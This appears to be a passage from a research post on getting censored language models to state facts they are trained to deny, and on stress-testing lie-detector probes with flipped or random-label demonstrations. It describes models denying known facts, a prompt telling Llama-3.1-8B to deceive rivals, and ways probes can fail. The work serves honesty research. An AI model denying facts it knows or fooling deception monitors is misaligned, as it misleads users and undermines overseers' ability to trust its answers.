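Few-shot prompting put 16 examples before the question. Each was a TruthfulQA question with the model's own correct answer, so the examples were truthful rather than flipped. Plain text completion replaced the usual chat format with a document in which a "Chinese AI" avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. Honesty fine-tuning trained the model to be honest about unrelated subjects.

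None of these methods gave the models the censored facts, so the facts must have come from the models themselves. With ten attempts at each question, honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the 8B model got right from 26% to 73%. Prompting also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with examples and to 82.6 with plain completion.

However, the truthfulness of the examples may not have mattered much, because examples from random chats unrelated to truthfulness also made the answers notably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of earlier exchanges weakens the model's tendency to refuse. If so, flipped demonstrations might also make a censored model more truthful for reasons unrelated to their labels, and a test would need demonstrations with correct labels and with random labels as controls.

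A simpler approach was to ask the model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. Averaged over true and false answers, Qwen3-32B was right 86% of the time and the 8B model 83%, compared with 92% and 96% for GPT-4.1 mini. Asking the models directly whether they had just said anything inaccurate was less accurate, at 75% and 34%. The 8B model reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

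### What flipped labels could add

Flipped labels could be used to stress-test probes easily, because they make the true answer and the expected answer differ without retraining the model. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary prompts, then test it on the same claims after correct, random and flipped demonstrations. The probe's readings should reverse along with the model's answers if it tracks the expected answer, and stay the same if it tracks the truth. Flipping only some kinds of demonstration, as with Alice and the companies, would test whether the probe follows one speaker's mistakes.

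Researchers should keep the probe fixed when comparing prompts. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. When each version had its own probe, scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. Most of the apparent change in the model therefore came from retraining the probe.

Flipped prompts could also supply training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe became more robust to personas that deny facts when its training included questions that force the opposite answer. But a probe that passes one such test may still fail others, as the role-play conversations showed.

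Flipped labels are much less promising as a direct way to get the truth from a model trained to deny it. Suppose the demonstrations are familiar claims with "true" and "false" swapped, and the last claim is a fact the model normally denies. If the model answers "false", it may be denying the fact as usual, or it may know the fact and be following the swapped labels. If it answers "true", it may have dropped the denial and ignored the swap, or it may have applied the swap to its denial. Testing more censored claims won't separate these explanations if the model denies every true one and affirms every false one, because its usual answers are then identical to truthful answers with the labels swapped.

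Unrelated labels would make a better test. If the demonstrations label familiar truths "K" and familiar falsehoods "L", a model that relies on its knowledge should label the censored fact "K", while one that repeats its denial should label it "L". Researchers would still need to include some censored claims whose answers they already knew, to check that the model had not carried its denials over to the new labels.
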